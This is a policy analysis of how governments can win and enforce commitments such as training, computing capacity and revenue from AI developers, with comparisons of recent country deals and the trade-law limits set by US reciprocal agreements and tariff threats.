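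Fines do badly on this test because p can be very small. The privacy group noyb said in 2025 that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had imposed on large companies under European data law, according to PPC Land. Many of the fines were under appeal, so the final share will probably be higher. But if p were 0.6%, it would take a fine of about $167 million to get a developer to spend $1 million on training.

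A deposit raises p because the government already has the money. The deposit can be a guarantee instead of cash. While OpenAI appealed its €15 million fine in Italy, the court required it to provide a guarantee for the full amount, payable on demand, and OpenAI did so within about two months. A bank that issues such a guarantee must pay when the government asks, and any dispute is settled afterwards. The guarantee does not help a government that loses in court, and Italy's became void when the judge annulled the fine.

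Suppose a developer agrees to train 500 engineers over two years at $4,000 each, a total of $2 million, and the government has an 80% chance of detecting a failure to do so. The deposit should then be a little more than $2.5 million. The agreement could divide the training into four stages of 125 engineers and return a quarter of the deposit after each. The remaining deposit would always be at least 1.25 times the cost of the remaining training, so the developer would never gain by stopping early.

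This works only if the duties are measurable, like the exam passes and computing time suggested earlier for offsets. The agreement should also set a date for each duty and name the body whose records will settle disputes, such as the university that sets the exam. For computing power, the records should come from both the researchers who used it and the developer that supplied it.

Public reports let outsiders notice problems that officials miss. They should include the number of people who enrolled, passed and found related work, and the computing time that local users received. They can leave out prices, so that a developer can still keep the cost of its concession from other governments. Indonesia's communications ministry has said that X's commitment on Grok contained "concrete steps", but the public can't judge the company's performance without knowing what those steps are.

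The ministry that signed a deal is a poor judge of it, because a failure would embarrass its minister. Indonesia gained from having two ministries involved. The investment minister promoted Apple's plant as a $1 billion investment, and the industry ministry valued it at a fifth of that. The national audit office could assess an AI agreement. The developer should pay for the audits in advance, into a fund that the auditors control, because otherwise the checks may stop when the budget runs short, as they seem to have done in South Africa.

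Penalties should start small, because a developer is more likely to believe a modest threat. If 50 engineers did not receive the agreed training, the developer could lose part of its deposit. If failures continued, the government could stop the developer from signing up new customers, as South Korea did with DeepSeek, and then exclude it from new public contracts. The government could reserve a full block for a developer that abandoned the agreement.

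Permission that expires gives the government another chance to enforce old promises. Apple paid its arrears for 2020 to 2023 when it needed a new certificate for the iPhone 16. Permission for an AI developer could likewise last two or three years, with renewal depending on the developer's record. The government would have to be willing to refuse renewal, which is much easier if it has kept a second supplier under contract.

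## What AI developers have agreed with governments

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have also offered subscriptions, training or data centres to countries that neither set conditions on sales nor threatened to shut the companies out. A government considering such a condition can use these agreements to judge what it would probably get without one.

### Nine agreements compared

OpenAI runs the most ambitious programme, OpenAI for Countries, which it launched in May 2025 to help governments build their own AI capacity in coordination with the US government. It aimed for ten partnerships in the first phase. The first was with the United Arab Emirates, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*. OpenAI and partners including the Emirati company G42 and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to set up a computing cluster in Abu Dhabi that would use one gigawatt of power, about the output of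 a large nuclear reactor. The UAE agreed to invest in OpenAI's data centres in the United States.

Later partners have mostly received software and advice. In November 2026, OpenAI and Chile's science ministry signed a memorandum of understanding, which is usually not legally binding. They will explore using AI in the ministry's paperwork, training civil servants and mentoring start-ups (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*). A joint team will decide the details later. Malta agreed in May to give its citizens free access to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of OpenAI's assistant.

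In February 2026, Anthropic signed a three-year memorandum with Rwanda, one of the world's poorest countries. It covers health, education and software for public bodies. Microsoft and Google have mainly pledged training. Microsoft promised in December 2025 to teach AI skills to 20 million people in India by 2030, and Google's cloud business agreed in July 2025 to train up to 100,000 British civil servants by 2030.

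At India's AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, several leading developers voluntarily committed to publish anonymous statistics on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages and cultural settings. These commitments could help poorer countries, but they do not provide training, computing power or money.

| Agreement | What the developer gives | What the government gives | Binding? | Number that outsiders could check | Delivered by early December 2026 | Did the right to sell depend on it? |
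|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and partners, UAE, 2025 | Computing cluster, ChatGPT "nationwide" | Site, power, investment in US data centres | Contract terms not public | 200 megawatts in 2026 | Two buildings finished, testing under way | No |
| OpenAI, Abu Dhabi, 2026 | AI tools for public bodies and energy firms | Business, and possibly investment in OpenAI | Four signed deals, terms unclear | None known | Too recent | No |
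| OpenAI, Malta, 2026 | ChatGPT Plus for citizens | Unclear | Unclear | Subscriptions in use | Unclear | No |
| OpenAI, Chile, 2026 | Training, advice to start-ups | Staff time, a place to test AI | No | None | Too recent | No |
| Anthropic, Rwanda, 2026 | Licences, training, credits, technical help | Access to ministries and schools | Probably not | 2,000 licences | Not confirmed | No |
| OpenAI, US public bodies, 2026 | No licence fee, half-price usage | Payment for usage | Yes, as a purchasing agreement | Both prices | On offer since September | No |
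| Microsoft, India, 2025 | Training | Nothing required | No | 20 million people by 2030 | 5.6 million in 2025, by Microsoft's count | No |
| Google, United Kingdom, 2025 | Training for civil servants | Nothing required | No known penalty | Up to 100,000 people by 2030 | Not confirmed | No |
| Several developers, New Delhi summit, 2026 | Usage statistics, tests in more languages | Nothing required | No | None | Not confirmed | No |

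In the US agreement, the developer set fixed prices. Most of the other agreements contain a target or a plan, and some include no number an auditor could use to show that the developer had failed. For example, Google's commitment to train "up to" 100,000 people sets no minimum.

### Training and subscriptions

Microsoft's Indian pledge is the largest, but it may have added little to what the company was already doing. In January 2025 Microsoft promised to train 10 million people by 2030, and by December it said it had trained 5.6 million, or about 500,000 a month. At that pace it would have reached the original target in the autumn of 2026 and the doubled target of 20 million in the spring of 2028, well before the 2030 deadline.

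The pace also limits how much each person could have learned. Teaching 500,000 people a month to build software with AI would take many thousands of instructors, so most trainees probably took short online courses. These may be useful, but they do little for a country short of machine-learning engineers.

Rwanda's agreement is much smaller and more specific. Anthropic lists 2,000 licences to Claude Pro, its paid assistant, for educators, and AI training for public servants. Government software teams get training, access to Anthropic's coding tools and an unspecified amount of API credits. Anthropic will also support the health ministry's plan to eliminate cervical cancer and its work on malaria and maternal deaths.

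At the 2025 US price of $20 a month, the licences would be worth $480,000 a year, or $1.4 million over the three years. There is one licence for every 7,000 Rwandans. A year's licence would cost about a quarter of Rwanda's GDP per person, so few teachers could have afforded one. Anthropic therefore loses almost no sales by giving them away, and its only real cost is running the model, but the gift may still do a lot of good.

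Anthropic had already agreed to provide those licences in an education partnership in the autumn of 2025, and the memorandum "formally codifies" that deal. *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership*, from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, also describes the memorandum as building on existing cooperation. The work with the health ministry and the public software teams is newer and harder to value, because Anthropic gave no sums or staff numbers.

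Press reports can make an offer seem larger than it is. Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) reported that the UAE would get ChatGPT Plus subscriptions for its entire population. At the list price of $20 a month, subscriptions for about 11 million people would have been worth $2.6 billion a year. In its announcement, OpenAI promised only to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", and people in the UAE could already use it. A government that wants subscriptions needs the signed agreement to specify their number, version and duration.

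Malta announced free OpenAI subscriptions for its citizens. Half a million subscriptions would cost $120 million a year at list price, but providing them would cost OpenAI far less. If 5% of recipients would otherwise have bought one, OpenAI would lose $6 million a year in sales and pay to run the model for the other 95%. The benefit to Malta depends on how much the state paid. If it paid a large part of the list price, it was buying subscriptions in bulk and giving them to citizens.

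### Who owns the computing power and who can use it

A government may have a data centre on its territory without any right to use the machines. To judge what it has gained, it needs to know who owns the buildings and chips, how much capacity local users can use, and what they will pay.

In the UAE, the local company G42 is building a campus planned for five gigawatts and will operate it with several American companies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). OpenAI's cluster would take up a fifth of the campus. The two governments agreed to reserve the computing power for US "hyperscalers", very large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, and for other cloud providers that they approve. An Emirati university could buy time from one of these companies, but the announcement included no fixed share or discount for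 it. Leicht expects G42 to sell computing services in the region and eventually train its own models there, so local use could grow.

Progress has been slower than the announcements suggested. OpenAI expected the first 200 megawatts, a fifth of its cluster and 4% of the campus, to be running in 2026. Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* on 8 December that G42's data-centre company has finished the two buildings that will house this capacity. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that the site is now entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and machines before customers can use them.

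War has complicated the rest. Iranian attacks on Gulf states that host American forces damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and Iran's military later named OpenAI's site as a target. Reuters reported in September that planners were replacing the single campus with smaller sites around the country, some possibly underground (Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*). Nobody has said publicly how this will affect the cost or the schedule.

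A November 2026 deal between the United States and Qatar sets a clear local share. The United States will allow exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, with up to 100,000 for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 for data centres in the country that American companies run, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). QAI must pay for its chips. If the whole order came to $30 billion, which fits the department's estimate of "tens of billions", QAI's third would cost about $10 billion.

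Britain's Stargate UK project is smaller. Leicht describes it as the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, reserved for specific public-sector uses. That may suit a government that knows what it needs, but it would not let Britain train a leading model.

Brazil set the local share by law rather than through an agreement with a developer. Its data-centre quota, at least 10% in the lower house's bill, is a share of processing capacity. This is a better measure than floor space or electricity because a company that gave local users its oldest chips would have to provide more of them. The quota does not require companies to provide the capacity for free.

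Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and reserves 10,000 for local users at a market price of $3 an hour per chip. Using one chip all year would cost about $26,000, so a university with $1 million could afford 38 of them. Local companies would need to spend $263 million a year to use the whole quota. If demand is high, the owner loses almost nothing by giving local users first refusal. If it instead gave universities free use of 100 chips, it would lose $2.6 million a year in sales. A much smaller quota could therefore be worth more to researchers if it is free.

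The terms should also cover what happens when nobody uses the reserved share. Chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, so leaving 10,000 of them idle would be wasteful. The operator could sell unused hours to foreign customers and pay part of the proceeds into a fund that buys computing time for local researchers. The operator would then have less reason to make the reserved share hard to use.

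### Did governments win these benefits?

None of the nine agreements clearly shows that a government won concessions. If one had, the developer would probably have improved its offer after a threat, or given that country something it denied to similar countries that asked for less. Chile, Rwanda and the UAE did not threaten to exclude anyone, and Microsoft was already exceeding the pace it promised in India. Some officials may have bargained hard in private, so the public record can't rule concessions out, but it contains no case that a government could cite as proof that pressure on an AI developer secured training or computing power.

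It is easier to show that developers were using discounts to win customers. The clearest evidence is how little they charge governments that already buy from them. In September 2026 OpenAI agreed to waive its licence fee, normally $15 a month per user, for US federal, state, local and tribal governments and to charge them half price for usage, according to its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*. California got the same terms in December, according to the company's *Expanding AI access for California's public servants*.

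An agency with 10,000 users would save $1.8 million a year on licences. If its usage would have cost $3 million at list price, it would still pay OpenAI $1.5 million, and more as its staff found new uses. The free licence removes the initial cost, and OpenAI makes its money from usage. A foreign government that accepted a free licence in return for market access might get only the developer's standard discount.

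The American offer is an imperfect baseline, though, because the US government regulates OpenAI and is a very large buyer, so its price may reflect bargaining power. Offers to similar foreign countries would be a better guide, and they vary. Malta got subscriptions for its citizens, while Chile got mentoring and a promise to agree on details. The difference could come from what each government asked for, what it paid or how much OpenAI wanted the publicity. Without the contracts, outsiders can't tell which of these factors mattered.

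Leicht gives a commercial reason for developers to accept low prices. Models from different companies are becoming easier to substitute for one another, so a long agreement with a government can protect a developer from competition. Software deals are fairly easy to leave, but a data centre that benefits a country can also make it dependent on one developer. The contract might require the data centre to run only that developer's models, or the developer might install chips that work best with its own models. Google, which designs its own chips, is well placed to do this.

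Free training can also tie civil servants to one company's assistant. A government could ask for courses that teach skills on several models, or for the right to use the teaching material with any supplier. Refusing would suggest that the developer valued the training mainly as marketing, although it might also have a fair objection to paying to train its rivals' customers.

The evidence that governments paid for their benefits is strongest in the Gulf. The UAE supplied the site and agreed to put money into OpenAI's American data centres. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reported that OpenAI signed its latest agreements in Abu Dhabi while funds from the region were discussing whether to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. The timing does not prove that one was given in exchange for the other, but a developer seeking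 that much money has a reason to please potential investors, and few other governments could offer the same inducement.

The UAE also supplies the campus with electricity, which at full capacity could equal a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). If the operators pay the full cost of that electricity, the UAE is simply selling it. If they pay less, the difference is a subsidy, which the government should subtract from any benefits it reports. The same applies to land, water and grid connections.

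There is less evidence that governments give developers data in return. In Chile, where critics raised the question, the memorandum does not authorise OpenAI to use state databases, according to Cooperativa's *Datos estatales* (2026), but the researcher Claudia López warned that later contracts could concentrate citizens' information with one supplier. Rwanda's agreement puts Anthropic's tools into the health ministry and schools, so the rules on patients' and pupils' records will matter there too. A government should settle these rules before it signs the first memorandum, because they will be harder to insist on once its staff rely on the product.

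The timing of the agreements also suggests that they were not concessions, because it matches US government announcements more closely than any deadline set by the UAE or Chile. President Trump unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus on 15 May 2025, and OpenAI announced its own cluster there a week later. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department named the first companies in its AI export scheme, and OpenAI announced its agreement with Chile the next day, with the scheme's support.

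These readings can all be partly true of one deal. A developer may be offering benefits to win a customer while the government subsidises the electricity, and a skilled negotiator may still get more training places than the first offer included. The additionality test used for arms offsets would help to separate these readings, because it compares a promise with what the seller provides where nobody sets a condition. Any government can begin with the public offers: free licences for American officials, free licences for some Rwandan teachers and, without any deal between governments, a year of free ChatGPT for Indians who signed up.

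Leicht thinks that countries without huge funds or spare power can still attract better offers by knowing what they want. Developers have too few staff to work out every country's needs, so a government that arrives with specific uses, willing buyers and a budget saves them effort. Several countries could do this together. This is milder bargaining than a market-access condition, since the country offers reliable demand instead of threatening to withhold it, and it may suit small markets such as Chile or Rwanda better.

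### What the United States lets developers promise

Most frontier developers are American, and so is Nvidia, which designs most of the advanced chips they use. A developer can offer a foreign government only what the US government allows. It controls chip exports directly, because the Commerce Department must authorise them to countries such as Qatar and the UAE. A country that wants a large data centre therefore has to satisfy the US government as well as the company.

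The United States attaches its own conditions to the Qatari deal, which requires controls on who can enter the data centres or use them remotely. Operators must also verify their customers' identities, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, will monitor compliance. The rules are meant to keep the chips away from users that the United States considers dangerous, but they also limit what Qatar can promise its own people, because it could not open the machines to every researcher or company that asked.

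Here the buying country accepts conditions instead of setting them. In its announcement, the Commerce Department presented the chip deal alongside a wider economic partnership with Qatar worth at least $1.2 trillion, which includes investment in the United States. The UAE had separately committed to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. Poorer countries cannot offer such sums, so they have less to trade for an export licence.

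The US government also promotes AI exports through its American AI Exports Program, which invites groups of companies to put together packages of hardware, data services, models, security and applications. Companies submitted 78 applications by July 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November the Commerce Department chose 33 groups led by 19 companies, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, because the Trump administration now calls AI "Super Intelligence".

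Under the American AI Exports Program, US officials will offer foreign buyers a "menu" of these packages. The chosen groups get diplomatic support, faster export reviews and priority when they seek federal finance (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*), but no guaranteed sales. Buying countries could get cheaper credit and wait less for licences.

American companies design the packages before any buyer states its needs, which favours the sellers. The five required layers do not include training for local people or a share of revenue, so a government that wants either must ask for it separately. Under a second route, which opened for applications on 30 November, companies can form a group around one foreign project and include only the parts it needs. A government that published a detailed tender requiring training and reserved capacity could make American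 companies build their offer around those terms.

The scheme may also make a developer less willing to accept hard conditions, because a company that depends on US officials for licences and diplomatic help will hesitate to sign a deal those officials dislike. Leicht notes that closeness to Washington can put off buyers who want to reduce their dependence on the United States, so some developers may prefer to keep their distance. OpenAI has chosen to be close to Washington. It leads groups in the export scheme and describes the Chilean partnership as one that the scheme supports.

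The US government can also withdraw access to a model after it has gone on sale, as it did in June 2026 with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), Anthropic said it received the order on the afternoon of 12 June and that the order did not specify the national-security concern. The company took both models offline the same day. It had released Fable 5 widely only that week, and had already restricted Mythos 5 to a few users because of its hacking abilities.

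Anthropic disputed the order and called it a misunderstanding. Stanciuc reported that the company thought the measure disproportionate. The government had lifted the restrictions by 1 July, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to The American Bazaar's *Trump administration reverses restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). The interruption lasted less than three weeks, about as long as Indonesia's block on Grok, but it affected every country at once, and no foreign government had a chance to object beforehand.

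A developer that had promised a ministry its newest model would have broken that promise through no fault of its own. Contracts often excuse a company from obligations that a government forbids it to meet, so the ministry might have had no claim to compensation. The risk is greatest for the most capable models, which countries seeking technological self-determination want most and security officials worry about most.

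Developers cannot promise what Washington will do, but a buying country can still decide in advance who bears the loss if access stops. The contract could let the country stop paying immediately, provide a refund, and extend its credits by the length of the interruption. The developer could also agree to keep an older model running, since officials are less likely to restrict one that has been on sale for a year, or to pay for a rival's service in the meantime. Training courses should use more than one model so that they can continue if one company is restricted.

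## Trade agreements, tariffs and other legal limits

A government that sets conditions on AI developers may break promises it has already made to other countries. Global trade rules from the 1990s leave a lot of room for such conditions, but reciprocal trade agreements leave less. In these bilateral deals, the United States has offered lower tariffs since 2025 in exchange for policy concessions. It can respond to a breach with tariffs that cost the other country far more than the benefits a developer would share.

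### World Trade Organization rules and investment treaties

The WTO's agreement on investment measures covers only trade in goods. It stops governments from requiring foreign investors to buy local products, so a rule that an AI data centre must buy a third of its cooling equipment from local factories would probably breach it. A government could still require the data centre to train local engineers or give universities computing time without breaching the agreement, because neither concerns goods.

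AI sold over the internet is a service, so the WTO's services agreement applies instead. Each member lists the sectors it has agreed to open, and in those sectors it cannot treat foreign suppliers worse than local ones unless it reserved the right to do so. Most of the lists date from the 1990s, so lawyers could disagree about whether an AI assistant belongs in a listed sector such as data processing. Even in unlisted sectors, a member must treat suppliers from all other members alike, apart from a few registered exceptions. A country that demanded training from OpenAI but let DeepSeek sell without that condition could have trouble defending the difference.

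Many investment treaties also ban "performance requirements", which are conditions, such as technology transfer, that governments attach to foreign investments. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact that includes Malaysia, has such a ban but lets governments require investors to employ or train local workers, provided the training doesn't force the investor to hand over a particular technology. Because these bans protect investments, a developer with a local data centre can invoke them more easily than one that only sells from abroad.

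Governments have more freedom when they buy things for their own use, because the main WTO rules on equal treatment largely exempt such purchases. A separate WTO agreement on government procurement bans offsets in the contracts it covers, but most of its members are rich, and Brazil, India, Indonesia, Malaysia and South Africa have not joined.

The exemption covers only what the government itself buys. India invoked it to defend the local-content rule in its solar auctions and lost, because the rule applied to panels while the government was buying electricity. A ministry buying an AI service would therefore take less legal risk by asking for training in that service than by requiring the supplier to use locally made servers in its data centre.

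WTO rules are also hard to enforce. The body that hears appeals has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved. The United States did this after a panel ruled in 2020 that its tariffs on Chinese goods broke WTO rules. A small country that breaches the rules therefore runs little risk of a WTO penalty, but it can't count on the WTO to stop American tariffs.

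### Malaysia's promises on training and computing power

Malaysia and the United States signed the *Malaysia - United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* on 26 October 2025. Article 3.4 bars Malaysia from making American companies "transfer or provide access to a particular technology", source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business. Malaysia also cannot make them buy, use or favour a particular technology.

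The article covers promises as well as demands, because Malaysia may not "enforce any undertaking" of this kind. If a developer promised to share its technology in return for permission to sell, Malaysia couldn't hold it to that promise. Companies can still share technology voluntarily through commercial agreements, according to MITI's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), a guide from Malaysia's trade ministry. A promise in a commercially negotiated contract is therefore safer than one in a licence.

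**Training** is the safest of the three demands. Article 3.4 does not mention it, and a course on using AI or on published machine-learning methods transfers no proprietary knowledge, though one in which a developer's engineers explained how they train their own models would. Placements inside a developer's technical teams fall somewhere between these two cases. Unlike the CPTPP, the agreement has no clause that expressly allows training requirements, so Malaysia would have to argue each case. Malaysia should also avoid requiring courses to use a named local model, because that could count as favouring a particular technology.

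It is less clear whether the article covers terms on **compute access**. A university that uses a developer's machines has "access" to them in the ordinary sense. But the rest of the list consists of production processes, source code and "other proprietary knowledge", which suggests that the article is about know-how. Renting time on a machine reveals no know-how. Malaysia could strengthen this argument by asking for an amount of computing capacity without naming a chip or model. A demand for a model's trained parameters would almost certainly breach the article, and a demand for access to a developer's newest model would be risky.

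Other articles weaken Malaysia's leverage over where a developer puts its machines and staff. Malaysia must allow data to cross "trusted borders" with appropriate protections, which makes it harder to insist that a developer process Malaysians' data locally. It also agreed to give American firms the same services commitments it has made to other countries, except its Southeast Asian neighbours. In the CPTPP, Malaysia agreed, with some exceptions, not to make foreign service suppliers open a local office. It may therefore be unable to require a developer that sells from abroad to employ a minimum number of local engineers.

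### The 6% fund and other revenue sharing

Malaysia had already tried something close to revenue sharing as a condition of market access. It required licensed social media and cloud companies, both local and foreign, to pay 6% of their revenue into a fund for mobile towers and fibre in underserved areas (Wong, *Malaysia-US Trade Deal*, 2025). In the annexes to its trade agreement with the United States, Malaysia promised to stop requiring American social media and cloud companies to pay this money "in order to operate in Malaysia" (White House, *Tariff Schedule of Malaysia*, 2025).

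Analysys Mason's *The economic impact of imposing contributions to the USP Fund* (2025), a consultancy paper that argued against the charge, put Malaysian demand for cloud services at about RM12.1 billion in 2024. At 6%, the fund could have collected up to RM726 million (about $160 million) a year from cloud companies. American firms' share would have been smaller. CCIA, an American industry group, had asked for cloud companies to be exempt in its *Malaysia's Barriers to U.S. Digital Service Suppliers* (2025).

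The promise names social media platforms and cloud providers. A developer that sells subscriptions to an AI assistant is not clearly either, so Malaysia could argue that it may still charge such a company. Malaysia's case would be weaker if Amazon or Microsoft resold the model through its cloud business. American officials may read the promise more broadly. In *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, a summary by the US Trade Representative's office, the exemption covers "online service providers". The joint statement on MITI's website uses the narrower wording.

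The two governments' summaries also differ on tax. Article 3.1 prohibits digital services taxes, or similar taxes, that discriminate against American companies "in law or in fact". The American summary leaves out the discrimination condition, which makes it seem that Malaysia gave up these taxes altogether. The signed agreement takes legal precedence, but as Pepper, Plowgian and Turley (2025) point out in *How Do US-Asia Trade Agreements Affect DSTs, FDDEI and VAT?*, it doesn't define a digital services tax or explain how to tell whether one discriminates in fact.

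Suppose Malaysia charged 2% on the local revenue of every AI developer with sales above RM100 million. The law would treat all developers alike, but if only American companies passed the threshold, the United States could call it discriminatory in fact. A lower threshold that also caught Chinese, European and Malaysian sellers would be easier to defend.

Malaysia's existing service tax on digital services is safer still. Foreign companies pay it on services such as streaming and cloud computing, while local companies pay a parallel domestic tax. Wong expected the agreement to exempt American firms, but MITI says the tax still applies to them. The tax raised RM1.6 billion in 2024, more than twice what the fund could have collected from cloud companies. Malaysia could spend some of this money on AI training without bargaining with any developer, though users probably pay much of the tax through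 higher prices.

### Public contracts and enforcement

Article 3.4 does not apply to government procurement, so a Malaysian ministry could ask bidders for training, computing time or even access to a model's inner workings. But the exemption covers only that article. Malaysia's promise not to discriminate against American digital services has no exemption for public contracts, although a footnote recognises Malaysia's right to regulate in the public interest. A tender with the same terms for every bidder would be easier to defend than one that singled out American developers.

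State-owned companies have less freedom than ministries because Malaysia must ensure that they buy on commercial grounds and do not discriminate against American services. A state oil company could ask a developer to train its own engineers, since any large customer might do so. A demand for free computing time for universities would be harder to justify because it brings the company no commercial benefit.

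The agreement has no court or tribunal to settle such questions. If either government thinks the other has broken a promise, it can act under its own law and has to consult first only "when practicable". Pepper and colleagues note that the Trump administration regards even value-added tax as discriminatory, although most tax specialists disagree because it applies equally to imports and local products. Malaysia may therefore have a good legal argument for a levy and still face tariffs if American officials reject that argument.

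### Indonesia and its neighbours

Indonesia's promises go further on local content. Under the *Indonesia - United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026), signed in February, Indonesia must exempt American companies and goods from local-content requirements. It had used such a requirement to win investment promises from Apple. The exemption appears under the heading "Industrial Goods", so Indonesia could argue that it does not cover AI services. But a developer could reply that the clause names American companies as well as goods, and therefore bars any local-content rule for the developer's data centre or language data.

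The agreement also stops Indonesia from making American digital platforms support local news organisations through paid licences, data sharing or profit sharing. This appears to clash with a 2024 presidential regulation on platforms' duties to publishers, according to The Jakarta Post's *US trade push rings alarm on data sovereignty, media control* (2026). An Indonesian version of Australia's news charge would probably breach the agreement. But the clause covers only news, so it doesn't clearly rule out payments to musicians or novelists whose work developers use for training.

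Indonesia's main articles on tax and technology transfer closely match Malaysia's, including the exemption for government procurement. Indonesia's deal bans only discriminatory taxes on digital service providers, although Public Citizen's *Deals Made Under Repealed Tariffs Should Be Reconsidered*, a paper from an American advocacy group, describes it as banning taxes on those providers. Indonesia's agreement lacks Malaysia's footnote on the right to regulate, and either side can end it with 30 days' notice, compared with 180 days for Malaysia's.

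According to Pepper and colleagues, writing in November 2025, Cambodia accepted the same limit on digital services taxes as Malaysia, and Thailand accepted it in a preliminary framework. Vietnam's framework contained no such promise at that time, and neither did the first American deals with the European Union and Britain.

### Which promises are in force

On 20 February 2026, the US Supreme Court removed much of what Malaysia had received in return by striking down the tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency-powers law. In March, Malaysia's trade minister said the agreement was "no longer applicable", but neither government had sent a formal notice ending it, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE. The agreement takes effect only after both sides certify that they have completed their legal procedures. If they have not done so, Malaysia is not yet bound by its promises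 and does not need to terminate the agreement.

Indonesia's agreement has the same requirement. In February, both governments still had domestic steps to complete, which they expected to begin within weeks, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Finalizes Trade Deal with Indonesia* (2026). There has been no clear public confirmation since then that they finished. Indonesia is probably still legally free to set conditions that the agreement would forbid, but doing so would put the deal at risk.

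The United States has been replacing the lost tariffs through Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows it to act against foreign policies it considers unfair. On 25 November 2026 the US Trade Representative determined that 14 economies' policies on manufacturing capacity were unreasonable and burdened American commerce (USTR (2026)). The office has proposed tariffs in response, but none is in effect yet. The table shows the maximum proposed rates, as reported in Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026).

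| Economy | Proposed maximum | If it concludes a reciprocal trade agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 35% | 20% |
| India | 25% | 17% |
| Singapore | 20% | 10% |
| China | 20% | No lower rate offered |
| Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Cambodia, Bangladesh | 18% | No lower rate offered |
| European Union, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan | 15% | No lower rate offered |

Vietnam, India and Singapore have a new reason to agree to commitments like Malaysia's. Officials in any of these countries who plan to impose a condition on AI developers should assume that American negotiators will ask about it.

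Malaysia now wants the benefits of the deal its minister had dismissed. In November Johari Abdul Ghani, the investment and trade minister, argued that Malaysia should keep the advantage of having signed early (Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'*, 2026). The government will seek a 19% ceiling on US tariffs in talks that may last until March 2027, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia to seek 19% US tariff ceiling in talks until March 2027* (2026).

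The proposed 18% looks lower than that, but Malaysian goods already face a 10% tariff connected with forced labour. Johari said the total could reach 28% (The Star's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%* (2026)). Newsroom America reports that American officials took existing Section 301 duties into account when setting the new rates, so the two tariffs may not be cumulative.

The agreement gives Malaysia only weak support for its claim. The 19% cap applied to the tariff in one executive order, which relied on the emergency law that the court ruled out as a basis for tariffs. The agreement also lets either country impose extra tariffs to remedy unfair trade, which is the purpose of Section 301. If Malaysia persuades the United States to honour the 19% cap, Malaysia will probably have to honour its own promises on digital taxes and technology too.

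### Digital services taxes under American pressure

Digital services taxes are the best test of whether a country can charge American technology companies and withstand the US response. Canada, India and Britain introduced such taxes, but only Britain kept its tax through the first round of trade talks in 2025.

Canada's tax would have taken 3% of large platforms' revenue from Canadian users, backdated to 2022. The parliamentary budget office had expected it to raise about C$7.2 billion over five years. On 27 June 2025, three days before the first payments were due, Trump broke off trade talks over the tax. Canada dropped it two days later and the talks resumed. Despite this concession, the United States raised its main tariff on Canadian goods from 25% to 35% that August, though goods that met the rules of the North American trade agreement stayed exempt.

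India ended its 2% levy on foreign companies' online sales in August 2024 and its 6% levy on their online advertising in April 2025, while it was trying to negotiate a trade deal. American tariffs on Indian goods still reached 50% in August 2025, half of that as a penalty for buying Russian oil.

Since 2020, Britain has charged a 2% tax on the local revenue of large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces. The tax raised about £800 million in the 2024–25 financial year. The United States responded in 2021 by proposing 25% duties on about $887 million of British goods, but it never collected them. Britain kept the tax in its May 2025 trade deal with the United States, under which most British goods faced a 10% tariff. France has also kept its 3% tax since 2019, and the United States suspended its planned duties on French handbags and cosmetics before they took effect.

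The pressure on Europe has since increased. In 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on goods from EU countries that were planning new digital services taxes (Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). A new AI levy would be more like these planned taxes than the ones Britain and France have charged for years. In July Trump also said the United States would investigate the EU over fines on American technology companies (CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*). A government that fined a developer for missing a training target might face a similar response.

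### Does retaliation make conditions unusable?

A country that exports a lot to the United States seems to risk losing more from a levy on AI sales than it would raise. India could raise about $24 million a year from a 1% levy on OpenAI's and Anthropic's estimated sales in India. It exported about $87 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so the eight-point difference between the two proposed tariff rates comes to about $7 billion a year in tariffs.

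That overstates India's loss, since some goods would be exempt and American buyers would pay part of the tariff. But if the tariff covered half of the exports and Indian companies bore a fifth of it, they would still lose about $700 million. The levy would then be worth charging only if it raised the chance of losing the lower rate by less than about 3.4 percentage points.

The same arithmetic explains why Malaysia gave up its fund. MITI warned that without the agreement the tariff would be at least 24% instead of 19%. Malaysia exported RM199 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, including RM56 billion of semiconductors, which faced a separate process. An extra five percentage points on the other RM143 billion would be about RM7 billion a year, nearly ten times the most the fund could have collected from cloud companies.

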